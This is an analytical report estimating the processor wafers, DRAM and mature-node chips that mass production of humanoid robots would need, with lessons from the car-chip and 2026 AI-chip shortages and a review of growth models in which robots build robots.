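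The many small chips cost little compared with the robot. All About Industries' *How Infineon powers the joints of humanoid robots with GaN* reports that Infineon estimates its potential sales at about $500 per humanoid, excluding the main processor, and that motor control makes up almost half of a robot's total chip cost. STMicroelectronics' *Humanoid robots* gives a similar figure, about $600. Each company counts only the kinds of chips it could supply, so the full cost of the small chips may be somewhat higher.

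### Wafers for the main processors

*Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that a million Jetson-class processors of about 400 mm² each would take about 10,000 wafers, which implies about 100 working chips per wafer.

The wafer's geometry supports this figure. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Dividing that by 400 mm² per chip gives 177 chips, but only about 143 whole ones fit because the wafer is round. At 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, the yield formula given earlier gives a yield of 67%, so about 96 chips work. On a less mature line with 0.3 defects per square centimetre, only about 43 would work, and the same robots would need more than twice as many wafers.

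At 240,000 wafers a year, a typical phase could supply 24 million robots.

| Robots built a year | Processor wafers a year | Phases needed | Share of 2028 world capacity at 7 nm and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.06% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 4 | 6% |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 42 | 60% |

The last column uses SEMI's forecast that capacity at 7 nm and below will grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. Chiam and colleagues expect wafer supply to tighten only when robots need tens of millions of processors a year, well after 2030. That fits the table, where robots would first fill a whole phase at 24 million a year.

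The cost of building chip factories is unlikely to be the main obstacle, even at a billion robots a year. At $25–35 billion per phase, the estimate given earlier for 2 nm, 42 phases would cost $1.1–1.5 trillion, or $210–290 per robot when spread over five years of output. The parts for one humanoid now cost $30,000 to $150,000, according to McKinsey. Lithography machines would be a harder constraint. At Patel's figure of 20 EUV passes per 3 nm wafer, making 10 million wafers a year would require about 340 EUV machines, nearly half the number he expects to exist in 2030.

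Each row of the table represents ten times as many robots a year as the row above it. A robot industry that doubled every year would go from one row to the next in 3.3 years, about as long as it takes to build a fab and start filling it. So when the industry was building 10 million robots a year and using less than half a phase, someone would already have to be building the four phases needed for 100 million a year.

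Robots will also need chips made on newer nodes than before. The Jetson module before Thor used an 8 nm Samsung process that was not in demand for AI data-centre chips. Chiam and colleagues expect Thor's successors to move to TSMC's 3 nm node and then to 2 nm, alongside Nvidia's data-centre processors.

### Memory

A robot with 128 GB of memory uses much more silicon for memory than for its processor. The 128 GB equals 1,024 gigabits, or 64 chips of 16 gigabits each. *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025) gives the area of a recent 16-gigabit Samsung chip as 36.68 mm². Sixty-four of them cover about 2,350 mm², almost six times the area of the processor. About 1,800 of these chips fit on a wafer. Assuming 90% of them work, one wafer holds enough memory for about 25 robots.

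Factories worldwide could start about 2.25 million DRAM wafers a month in 2025, or 27 million a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) puts world DRAM capacity for 2026 at about 40 exabytes, or 40 billion gigabytes.

| Robots built a year | Memory | DRAM wafers a year | Share of 2025 wafer capacity | Share of 2026 capacity in bytes |
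|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.13 exabytes | 40,000 | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 1.3 exabytes | 400,000 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 100 million | 13 exabytes | 4 million | 15% | 32% |
| 1 billion | 128 exabytes | 40 million | 150% | 320% |

The two shares differ by about a factor of two because the wafer estimate assumes a recent process for all the robots' memory. Much of the world's capacity uses older processes, which fit fewer bits on a wafer, or makes HBM, which takes about four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Building a billion robots a year would require about 22 memory fabs, each producing 150,000 wafers a month.

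Memory would probably run short before processors, though this depends on which processors robots need. Building 100 million robots a year would take 15–32% of recent world memory capacity. If 7 nm processors are good enough, they would take about 10% of 2024 capacity at 7 nm and below, so memory is clearly the tighter limit. If robots need 3 or 5 nm processors, these would take about 26% of the world's 2025 output at those nodes, and neither limit is clearly tighter.

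DRAM capacity grows by only 10–15% a year, so it takes five to seven years to double. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) explain in *Memory Mania* that memory makers used to get most of their growth by shrinking the memory cell, but density has only about doubled in the past decade. Changing the process in an existing fab still helps. Samsung's newest process gives about 70% more bits per wafer than the one two generations earlier, but that is a smaller increase than one doubling of a robot fleet.

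Robot designers are already reducing the memory in each robot because supply is short. On 1 October 2026 Musk said that Tesla's planned AI6 processor for Optimus would have 144 GB instead of 216 GB, partly to save money and partly to secure enough memory for production, according to *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* (박, 2026). The same supply of memory would then cover 50% more robots. For the earlier AI5 processor, he halved the memory from 144 GB to 72 GB, then raised it to 96 GB the next day because Tesla would have been almost the only customer for its suppliers' 72 GB configuration, their smallest. Musk expects little loss of performance, since robots are limited more by how fast memory delivers data than by how much it holds, but nobody can test this until the processors and robots are in production.

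Each robot could need more or less memory than this. The smallest module in the Thor family has 16 GB, according to Connect Tech, which builds products around Nvidia's modules. At that size, a billion robots would need 40% of the world's 2026 capacity instead of 320%. But that module has much less computing power, so it would suit simpler robots. The memory maker Micron expects robots to need 200 GB or more each by 2030, according to TechRadar's *'Robots could need 200GB+ of DRAM'*. Micron would profit from such demand, but its figure is lower than Tesla's original plan for AI6.

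For now, robots use very little memory in total. 박 cites a forecast by the research firm Counterpoint that the main computers of humanoids will need 172,000 terabits of DRAM in 2030, up from 8,300 in 2026. Demand would double about every 11 months, as fast as in many robot-growth scenarios. The 2030 total would still be only 0.02 exabytes, or 0.05% of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026. That is enough for about 170,000 robots at 128 GB each.

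### Mature-node chips

Cars are the best comparison for the cheaper chips. The average car contains about $600 of chips and the world builds about 90 million cars a year, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Chip Sales Won’t Rival GenAI Anytime Soon*. That comes to $54 billion a year, within the $51–77 billion that market researchers estimate for all car chips. A humanoid's small chips cost about as much as an average car's chips. Building 10 million robots a year would therefore add roughly a tenth as much demand as cars do, 100 million would add about as much, and a billion about ten times as much.

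The comparison is rough, because some of a car's $600 pays for processors and memory. It is also in dollars, and converting dollars to wafers requires a guess about chip size. If the 1,000 to 2,000 chips in a robot average 2 to 5 mm² each, they would cover 2,000 to 10,000 mm², and one wafer would supply enough for about 7 to 35 robots. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, at its planned 45,000 wafers a month, could supply about 4 to 19 million robots a year.

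On the same guess, building a billion robots a year would take roughly 30 to 140 million wafers for their small chips, at least three times as many as for their processors. The world's 300 mm fabs can start about 120 million wafers a year for all kinds of chips, based on the monthly capacity that Tom's Hardware cites. Older fabs that use smaller wafers add to this total. So the supply of mature-node chips would hardly limit a fleet that grew by 10 million robots a year, particularly while demand for car chips is weak, but it could limit one that grew by hundreds of millions.

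McKinsey also sees little risk of a shortage of motor electronics at the volumes it expects up to 2035. It rates position and motion sensors as a medium risk because makers have to adapt them for robots, not because factories lack capacity. Its high-risk parts are mostly mechanical: compact gearboxes, the roller screws that drive some limbs, rare-earth magnets, and force and touch sensors. It treats computing as a problem of integration and safety certification rather than chip supply. This is convincing at present volumes, since a million robots would add very little to the totals in the wafer and memory tables. But McKinsey contrasts gearboxes with electronics, "where capacity can be added rapidly". That may be true of circuit-board assembly, but chip capacity can't be added rapidly once existing fabs are full.

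### Larger models and shared computing

The estimates so far assume each robot has one processor like Jetson Thor's. Most leading robot models have about 5 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and the most demanding models already need much more computing power than one Thor provides. Nvidia's DreamZero generates a video of what is likely to happen next and derives the robot's movements from it. It needed two GB200 data-centre processors (GPUs) to update about seven times a second. Chiam and colleagues estimate that this is roughly twenty times the computing power of a Thor.

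With twenty Thors in each robot, one phase would supply only 1.2 million robots a year instead of 24 million. The processors would also draw up to 2.6 kilowatts, which could drain a humanoid's battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours in about 45 minutes, even if the robot didn't move.

Chiam and colleagues therefore expect many robots to run the most compute-intensive part of their model in a data centre. In many designs, a large network makes a plan a few times a second and a small one turns it into motor commands hundreds of times a second. The large network can tolerate a short delay because the robot can keep following its last plan while it waits for the next. The small network has to stay on the robot because its commands can't wait that long. Companies disagree about how much of the model to run in a data centre. Figure, an American humanoid maker, runs its whole model onboard, while the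 robot-software company Physical Intelligence runs its latest one on a data-centre GPU.

Chiam and colleagues tested how many robots one GPU could serve by running DreamZero on an Nvidia B300, which has about 14 times the computing power of a Thor. Each run of the model gives a robot instructions for the next 1.6 seconds, and the robot stalls if the next instructions take longer than that to arrive. The GPU served the robots one after another and could handle at most seven. With seven robots, 99% of responses arrived within 1.16 seconds and none came too late.

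A seventh of a B300 is equivalent to about two Thors, a tenth of the twenty that DreamZero first seemed to need. Most of the reduction came from changes in how the model ran. Chiam and colleagues used Nvidia's optimisations, cut the repeated refinement of each video to a single step, and required a new plan only every 1.6 seconds. If software can reduce the computing per robot this much for one model, the earlier figure is a poor basis for forecasting chip demand in the 2030s. As they have done with language models, developers may use such savings to run larger models rather than to buy fewer chips.

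Seven robots per GPU is also about where sharing starts to save logic wafers, according to Chiam and colleagues. The yield formula gives the same answer. A B300 contains two chips of about 800 mm², so the 29 working chips per wafer calculated earlier are enough for 14 GPUs. The same wafer could instead yield about 100 Thor-sized processors, or about seven for each GPU. So at seven robots per GPU, a fleet needs about as many wafers as in the table above, but each robot can use a model too heavy for its own processor.

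Chiam and colleagues put the break-even point for memory at about five robots per GPU, but this is less certain. A B300 has 288 GB of HBM. At the fourfold ratio that TrendForce reports, making that much HBM takes as much wafer capacity as making 1,152 GB of ordinary memory, the amount in nine Thors. A GPU serving seven robots would therefore use more memory capacity than seven Thors. Robots that share a GPU still need a small onboard computer for balance and safety, which adds to both totals.

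The test has other limits. Chiam and colleagues used a single model and assumed a network delay of 10 milliseconds, so the GPUs would have to be in or near the building where the robots work, and robots in places with poor connections could not rely on them. They also skipped the retraining that normally goes with the single-step shortcut and did not check how well robots would do their tasks. However, models that go straight from images to movements, without generating video, let a GPU process many robots at once, so one GPU might serve far more than seven.

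The table shows what these choices would mean for 100 million robots a year, assuming that a GPU lasts as long as the robots it serves. It leaves out the small onboard computers.

| Computing for each robot | Logic wafers a year | Phases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU shared by 20 robots | 0.35 million | 1.5 |
| One GPU shared by 7 robots | 1 million | 4 |
| One Thor onboard | 1 million | 4 |
| Two Thors onboard | 2 million | 8 |
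| Two GPUs per robot, as DreamZero first needed | 14 million | 58 |

The highest figure is 40 times the lowest, a difference of about five doublings. If a fleet doubled every year, the choice of model and how it runs could therefore shift the date of a wafer shortage by about five years. Uncertainties about yields and construction times each have a smaller effect.

Training the models also takes data-centre chips, but a company can train one model for its whole fleet, so this demand need not grow in proportion to the number of robots. Today's robot models are also far smaller than leading language models, which have trillions of parameters.

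### Forecasts of robot chip sales

Most industry forecasts are for a small market over the next decade. In 2025 Semiconductor Engineering estimated that about 3.5 million robots of all kinds would be sold worldwide in 2035, at about $100,000 each. With $2,000 of chips per robot, chip sales would be $7 billion. If the average price fell to $50,000, the same spending would buy twice as many robots, with $14 billion of chips. Either figure is less than 1% of its forecast of $1.5 trillion or more for the whole chip market. Even if every robot had a Thor-sized processor, making the processors would take only 35,000 to 70,000 wafers, less than a third of one phase's yearly output.

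The $2,000 figure is the value of the chips in a high-end car, which has cameras, processors and motor controllers similar to a humanoid's. It looks low for a humanoid. Xiao found that chips made up about 10% of a humanoid's parts cost in 2025 and expects 21% by 2031. At 10%, the chips would cost $3,000 to $15,000, based on McKinsey's range for the cost of parts.

The number of robots matters more. Semiconductor Engineering took it from a forecast for industrial robots, most of which are arms fixed to a factory floor. It did not expect humanoids to sell in large numbers before 2035. The estimate it cited of 1,000 humanoids worldwide is already out of date, since the Chinese company Unitree alone reported selling 5,500 in 2025, according to STMicroelectronics. Xiao's own forecast for chips in all kinds of robots is also cautious, with sales growing by 14.6% a year and roughly doubling over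 the next five years.

Forecasts for the 2040s are much larger. Morgan Stanley expects the market for the main AI processors and sensors in humanoids to reach $305 billion by 2045 (*Morgan Stanley projects a humanoids chip TAM of $305B by 2045*). At $2,000 of these parts per robot, that would be about 150 million humanoids a year, and making their processors would take the output of about six phases. TSMC forecasts 650 million humanoids in use by 2050, according to TrendForce. If each lasted ten years, replacing them would take 65 million a year, and their processors would need fewer than three phases.

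None of these forecasts assumes that robots build more robots, but steady doubling would at first look much like Semiconductor Engineering's forecast. Xiao describes humanoid sales as rising from thousands to tens of thousands a year. If sales were 20,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, they would reach about 10 million in 2035, not far above Semiconductor Engineering's higher figure of 7 million robots. The processors for those 10 million robots would still fill less than half of one phase. In 2038, sales would pass 80 million and their processors would fill more than three phases, which chipmakers would have had to start building by about 2035.

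## What chip shortages show about who gets supply

Construction times show when new capacity arrives. Two recent shortages provide evidence on who gets the output of existing fabs and how quickly that output can shift from one product to another. From 2020 to 2023 carmakers ran out of cheap chips made mostly on mature nodes. In 2026 the growth of AI has caused a worldwide shortage of leading-edge wafers and memory.

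### The car chip shortage

When the pandemic closed car plants in spring 2020, carmakers cut their chip orders. Chipmakers gave the capacity to makers of PCs, phones and other electronics, which were selling well. Car sales then recovered sooner than the industry expected, and by the time carmakers reordered in late 2020, chipmakers' production lines were full. The shortage got worse in early 2021, when a winter storm shut several fabs in Texas and a fire damaged a Renesas fab in Japan.

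Most of the missing parts were microcontrollers and power chips, many of which cost only a few dollars. A car can't be sold without them, so General Motors had about 95,000 nearly finished vehicles waiting for parts in mid-2022. The data firm S&P Global Mobility estimated in 2023 that the shortage had reduced the industry's output by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021 and about 3 million in 2022. The 2021 loss was about a tenth of a normal year's output. Other firms' estimates for that year differ by a few million because each firm has to guess how many cars would otherwise have been built.

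Carmakers could have afforded to pay more for chips. The consultancy AlixPartners forecast in September 2021 that the industry would lose $210 billion of revenue that year on 7.7 million unbuilt cars, or about $27,000 per car. The chips in an average car cost about $600. But paying more could not get carmakers chips within weeks. Wafers take months to process, and a carmaker must test another company's chip, and often rewrite software, before using it. Most carmakers also bought their electronics from suppliers, which bought chips from chip companies, which ordered many of the wafers from TSMC and other contract manufacturers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2021 that a car chip took seven or eight months to get through this chain.

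### How the car shortage ended

Chipmakers first eased the shortage by switching existing capacity to car chips. After requests from several governments, TSMC gave these chips priority and planned to make 60% more microcontrollers in 2021 than in 2020. Even so, 2021 was the worst year for lost car production, partly because the supply chain was long and stocks had run down. A US Commerce Department survey found that the typical chip buyer's stock of key parts had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

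Demand for other products then fell, which freed capacity on some of the production lines that car chips needed. Worldwide phone shipments dropped by about 11% in 2022 and PC shipments by about 16%, according to the research firm IDC. By mid-2023, S&P Global Mobility considered the shortage mostly over.

New fabs that companies announced in response to the shortage came too late to relieve it. TSMC's first Kumamoto fab and Texas Instruments' Sherman site, both announced in November 2021, started production in December 2024 and December 2025. Some fabs begun before the pandemic helped, such as Bosch's in Dresden, which opened in 2021, and so did machines added to existing buildings. The available figures don't show exactly how much each source contributed, but the dates imply that most of the relief came from reassigned capacity, capacity already under construction and weaker demand elsewhere.

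Robots use many of the same parts as cars, and more of them. Suppose a robot contains 200 different types of chip and each type is in stock 99% of the time, independently of the others. All 200 would then be in stock only 13% of the time (0.99^200). Holding spare chips would help, and small parts are cheap to store. A robot maker that had bought a year's supply of microcontrollers could have kept building robots through much of the car chip shortage.

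Being able to change parts quickly also helps. Tesla responded to the shortage by adapting its electronics and software to chips from other suppliers, and its deliveries rose by 87% in 2021 while many rivals were closing plants. Tesla was already growing fast and had cut its orders less than others, so substitution explains only part of the increase. Still, Tesla's response shows that a shortage of one chip need not stop a manufacturer that controls its own software.

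### The 2026 shortage

The current shortage has a different cause. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) attributes it mainly to nearly all the major AI processors moving to TSMC's 3 nm node at about the same time. Nvidia, Google and Amazon previously used older nodes for most of their AI processors, while most 3 nm wafers were used for phone and PC chips. The processors and networking chips that surround an AI processor moved to 3 nm too.

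TSMC was not ready for the AI boom that began in late 2022, and its yearly capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Memory makers were even less prepared because they had stopped building fabs after their losses in 2023. Each new AI processor also carries more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which uses far more wafer capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory.

Memory prices have risen far more than wafer prices. Patel said in March that ordinary memory had gone from $3–4 a gigabyte to about $12 within a year, and he expected the price to double again. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported an expected price rise of 15% for 3 nm wafers in the second half of the year. In July Wei said that TSMC's customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase, and that he was jealous of a memory maker's 86% gross margin (TSMC's own was 67.7%). So memory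 goes largely to whoever pays most, while TSMC allocates its wafers mainly by means other than price.

Much of the shortage has fallen on phones and PCs. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of memory, so the price rise adds roughly $100 to the cost of making one. Cheap phones have thinner margins, and memory makes up a larger share of their cost. Patel said that the Chinese brands Xiaomi and Oppo were halving their production of low-end and mid-range phones.

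Forecasts of the total damage vary widely, even within one firm. Patel thought that worldwide phone sales might fall by 27% in 2026, from 1.1 billion to 800 million, and then to 500–600 million in 2027. In an article published the same month, his firm forecast a fall of only 10–15% in shipments of consumer devices. TSMC's results so far fit a milder decline. Its smartphone revenue fell by 11% in the first quarter and 4% in the second, when phone orders are often weak anyway. Revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose by 20% in each quarter. Wei said in April that expensive phones were still selling well.

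*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that leading-edge nodes and advanced packaging were both still in short supply. In July, an analyst had asked Wei whether supply would still be short at the end of 2027. Wei did not answer directly, but he expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip along the way.

### More 3 nm wafers from existing fabs

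TSMC's new 3 nm fabs will not produce anything before 2027, so until then its extra wafers must come from existing fabs. TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work and using its 7, 5 and 3 nm capacity more flexibly. SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC was also sending wafers to other fabs for some steps, and expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

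These measures appear to have worked quickly. TSMC does not publish its capacity by node, but *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) relays Taiwanese press reports that its 3 nm output would rise from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026. That one-year increase of 50,000–60,000 would match the output of two and a half to three new leading-edge phases. Some of it probably came from new machines in cleanrooms that still had space, rather than from conversion.

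Each conversion takes wafers away from another node. Jetson Thor is made on N4, which belongs to the 5 nm family, so converting 5 nm lines can reduce the capacity available for it. This may be tolerable because Nvidia's data-centre processors are moving from that family to 3 nm, but a robot maker that was counting on spare 5 nm capacity could find that TSMC had already converted it.

Chipmakers can reassign cleanroom space too. TSMC told investors in April that it would close two old fabs and use the space to support leading-edge production. One specialises in gallium nitride, a material for the efficient power transistors that some robot makers want in their robots' joints. TSMC says it can still supply its existing customers, but robot makers who want more of these parts may have to buy them elsewhere. Patel says Micron has similarly bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips.

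Converting a fab between logic and memory is much harder. The two need different proportions of machines and different chemical processes, so Patel does not think a logic fab could quickly become a memory fab. A surplus of processors would therefore do little to help a robot maker short of memory.

### The case that robot makers would come last

Chiam and colleagues, in their September article on robot computing, put Nvidia's gross margin on Jetson, its processor modules for robots, in the mid-60s percent, against the mid-to-high 70s for its Blackwell data-centre processors. They expect Jetson to compete for wafers "from the back of the queue". A robot maker that buys Jetson modules depends on both how many wafers TSMC allocates to Nvidia and how many of those Nvidia uses for robots.

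TSMC has to ration wafers. It says it does not "play favorites" among customers, but Chiam, Xie and Wang wrote that AI customers were getting clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. Patel's account suggests that the timing and firmness of an order also matter a great deal. Nvidia did well because it signed orders it could not cancel, and did so much earlier than Google or Amazon. When Google asked for more wafers late in 2025, TSMC said that 2026 was sold out and that Google might get 5–10% extra. Even for a company as rich as Google, money did not make up for ordering late, as carmakers had also found in 2021.

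A new robot company would have trouble convincing TSMC that the demand behind an early order was real. Wei said in July that he thinks each customer reports its demand honestly but that the total is still too high, so TSMC makes its own judgement. It also checks whether data centres are ready for the chips, so that the chips do not end up in storage. A company that planned to double its robot output every year would be asking TSMC to reserve wafers for robot factories that had not yet been built.

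However, smaller or less profitable customers are not always served last. Patel said that TSMC was keener to supply Amazon's general-purpose processors than its AI processors, because it saw general-purpose processors as a steadier business. TSMC might also favor robot makers once their sales had grown steadily for several years, but if sales grew very fast, they would look more like the AI business that TSMC is wary of.

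### The case that they could outbid others

Patel's data centre figures, given earlier, allow a rough estimate of what a robot maker would have to pay. One gigawatt of AI chips takes about 61,000 logic wafers and 170,000 memory wafers, and the data centre costs about $50 billion. The same wafers would make processors for about 6.1 million robots, at 100 robots per logic wafer, but 128 GB of memory each for only about 4.25 million, at 25 robots per memory wafer. Memory is the tighter limit, so the $50 billion comes to about $11,800 per robot.

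So a robot maker that could pay $11,800 for a robot's main computer would match everything the data centre's owner spends, including the building and power supply. If a robot could do the work of someone paid $40,000 a year, that would be about three and a half months' wages. Data-centre owners could bid higher. Patel suggested that a gigawatt might support $100 billion of AI revenue or other value, which would double the figure to about $23,500. That is still affordable if the robot works for several years, but its earnings must also cover its body, electricity and repairs. The estimate ignores differences between the types of wafer. Its main weakness is that it assumes robots can do a whole job, so it is of little use for judging how much a maker of less capable robots could pay.

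Makers of cheap phones have already stopped production because of higher memory prices, but few robot makers would. At $12 a gigabyte, 128 GB of memory costs about $1,540, which is about $1,000 to $1,150 more than before. The increase is 1–4% of the $30,000–150,000 that McKinsey gives for a humanoid's parts. Robot makers would still notice it, as Tesla's decision to put less memory in its planned AI6 processor shows.

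Jetson's lower margin may not last either. The September article predicts that Nvidia will raise prices once there is demand. A robot maker can also avoid Nvidia's queue by designing its own processor, and avoid TSMC's queue by using another manufacturer. Tesla designs its own chips and has contracted Samsung to make them in Texas. Patel thinks there will be less competition for Samsung's production line because few AI companies use it, though Nvidia has recently started to.

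### How far released capacity would go

Phones and PCs still use a lot of the chipmaking capacity that robots need. SemiAnalysis estimated in March that phones would take 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026, and that 25% of these could instead yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. The same wafers would be enough for about 11 million robots. Selling fewer consumer devices would also free up memory.

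| Capacity released in 2026 | Amount | Robots it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of phones' 3 nm wafers | 22,000 wafers | 2.2 million |
| 25% of phones' 3 nm wafers | 109,000 wafers | 11 million |
| All of phones' 3 nm wafers | 437,000 wafers | 44 million |
| Memory from a 10% fall in consumer shipments | 11 billion gigabits | 11 million |
| Memory from a 25% fall | 28 billion gigabits | 27 million |
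| Memory from a 50% fall | 55 billion gigabits | 54 million |

The last column assumes one processor the size of Thor's and 128 GB of memory per robot. The memory figures may be too high, because phone makers cut their cheapest phones first, and those contain the least memory.

If humanoid production doubled every year, it would reach 10 million a year in 2035. Existing fabs could supply enough chips for that many robots with a quarter of the 3 nm wafers that phones use today and the memory freed by a 10% fall in consumer shipments. Robot makers could not get this capacity immediately just by paying more. They would first need a processor designed for the right node, which takes more than a year, and the chips would then take months to make.

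AI companies want the same capacity and are taking it first. SemiAnalysis projects that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. AI's share is rising partly because phone processors are moving to 2 nm. Apple has most of the 2 nm wafers in 2026, and Patel expects its share to fall to about half in 2027 and then drop sharply. So phone makers will still have leading-edge capacity to give up for a few years, but robot makers may have to compete for it with data centres rather than with phone makers.

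### When there is nothing left to reassign

The growth in demand during both shortages was small compared with what a large, fast-growing robot industry would create. The Commerce Department's survey found that typical demand for chips was 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, yet car production fell by millions of vehicles. TSMC expected its revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026, according to Zhang, and its supply was still short. A robot industry that doubled every year would need 100% more chips every year. Other users would hardly notice while the industry was small, but they would once it was building tens of millions of robots a year, because each doubling would take more capacity than all the previous ones together.

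If robots doubled every year, by about 2037 they would need as many 3 nm wafers as phones use now, based on the figures in the table. Converting 5 nm production to 3 nm would not delay this limit for long. By Epoch AI's 2025 figures, replacing every 5 nm wafer with a 3 nm wafer would multiply total 3 nm output by 2.7, or about one and a half doublings. The actual increase would be smaller, because a 3 nm wafer takes more work to make than a 5 nm wafer.

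After that, robot makers could grow only as fast as new fabs opened, unless they took wafers from data centres. Neither shortage shows how fast chipmakers would build if they had several years of firm orders at very high prices. The shortage of car chips ended before most of the fabs built in response were ready, and some of them opened when demand was weak. Chipmakers that remember such slumps may not build until robot makers pay in advance.

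## Growth models of robots that build robots

The faster robots multiply, the sooner robot makers would run out of chips to take from other buyers. Today people build robots, so the number of workers limits how many factories a country can run. If robots could do all the work of making robots, including mining, making machine tools and constructing factories, each generation of robots could build a larger one. Several researchers have estimated how fast such an economy would grow. Most expect it to double about once a year, and none models the construction time of chip factories separately.

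### Two routes to a one-year doubling

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages. In the first, AI systems coach human workers through phones and sensors. This might raise physical output about tenfold. Better workers would contribute a factor of two, better-run firms a factor of three, and office workers moving into manual jobs another factor of two. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and automatic factories build more robots. This is the stage that would need robot chips in large numbers. In the third stage, nanotechnology allows very small machines to build a wide range of objects, and the number of these machines could eventually double in days or weeks.

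Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the first doubling of that stage would take. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

One method estimates how quickly factories could double by comparing what they produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines (Forethought's note mistakenly prints billions). If all that output were more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. The calculation ignores human labour, which makes up roughly half the cost, but Forethought expects factories that run day and night to more than make up for this. It then divides the two years by two to four, because very capable AI would run the factories better, to get a year or less.

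The other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, if it matched the best workers, do twice as much per hour, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought considers that figure too low. A price of $100,000 spreads the cost of the robot factory over perhaps ten years of production. If the fleet doubled in one year, the cost of new factories would have to be recovered in one year, which would multiply the factory's share of a robot's cost by ten. A five-month doubling would also require building factories in weeks, at great expense. Both added costs become tolerable at a doubling time of around two years, so Forethought estimates one to two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year or less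 because AI could replace the engineers and managers, who may account for half of a robot's cost.

The note describes these figures as rough. Its main text puts the first doubling at "on the order of a year", while its appendix ends with "a few years".

The note treats construction time as a small correction because determined builders have finished very ambitious factories in under a year. Car plants have been built that quickly, but the fabs in VerWey's data took nearly two years on average. A fab is also slow by Forethought's first method. If a 2 nm wafer sells for about $30,000, a phase that makes 240,000 wafers a year earns $7.2 billion annually from $25–35 billion of buildings and machines. It would take three and a half to five years to produce its own value, even before paying for materials. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats better chip technology as a separate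 feedback loop, but the robot estimate doesn't make this distinction.

### Converting car factories

The fastest scenarios start with existing factories. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd starts from the world's car industry, which makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If converted car plants could produce half that weight in humanoid robots of about 80 kilograms each, they would make roughly a billion robots a year, and might reach that rate in under five years. Todd calculates that without conversion, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of annual doubling. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past expansions. He also warns that a part such as a sensor might run short.

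A humanoid weighs about a twentieth as much as a car but contains small chips of about the same total value. Converting every car plant to build humanoids would therefore free enough small chips for about 90 million robots, roughly a twentieth of the number estimated by weight. Car plants have no machines that could make chips for the rest.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, expects a much faster expansion. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a discussion of Todd's post, he guessed that the world would be making a billion robots a year about five years into a wartime-style effort run by humans, or within about a year if superintelligent AI ran it. An ordinary fab project started at the beginning of that year would not finish in time. If every robot had 128 GB of memory, the world's 2026 memory production capacity would equip only about 310 million robots.

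The AI 2027 scenario itself, published in April 2025, uses smaller numbers. In it, superintelligent systems direct human workers in special economic zones to convert factories and then build new ones. The zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Their economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the rest of the world makes it grow faster. AI 2027 notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

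Twelve million robots a year is about 750 times the world's humanoid output in 2025. Their processors would fill only half of one leading-edge factory phase, and their memory would take 2–4% of world capacity. So chips would not prevent this part of the scenario, provided robot makers could buy them. But if output then doubled every year, it would reach 96 million a year by the end of 2031. Making that many robots would require all the processors from four phases and as much as 30% of the world's 2026 memory capacity. Companies would have to start building most of that extra capacity by about 2029.

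AI Futures Project has since changed its forecast of when powerful AI will arrive more than its forecast of how fast robots will multiply. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model did. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. *AI 2040* (2026), which describes the policy the group recommends, assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not intervene. In its scenario, the two governments negotiate limits on robot production, yet world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 1.3 years, according to a footnote quoted by a reader. A later start would give chipmakers more time to expand, but they would use it only if they expected the demand.

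### What a construction delay does

A simple equation shows how waiting for factories slows growth. It is an illustration rather than a forecast. Let N be the capacity in use, and suppose the capacity added at time t is proportional to what existed L years earlier, when construction began:

N′(t) = k × N(t − L)

Here k is the new capacity that each unit of existing capacity starts per year. If N grows at a constant rate g, then g × e^(gL) = k, and the doubling time is 0.69/g.

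| Construction delay (L) | Doubling time if k = 2 a year | Doubling time if k = 0.69 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 years | 1 year |
| 1 year | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 1.15 years | 2 years |
| 3 years | 1.45 years | 2.4 years |

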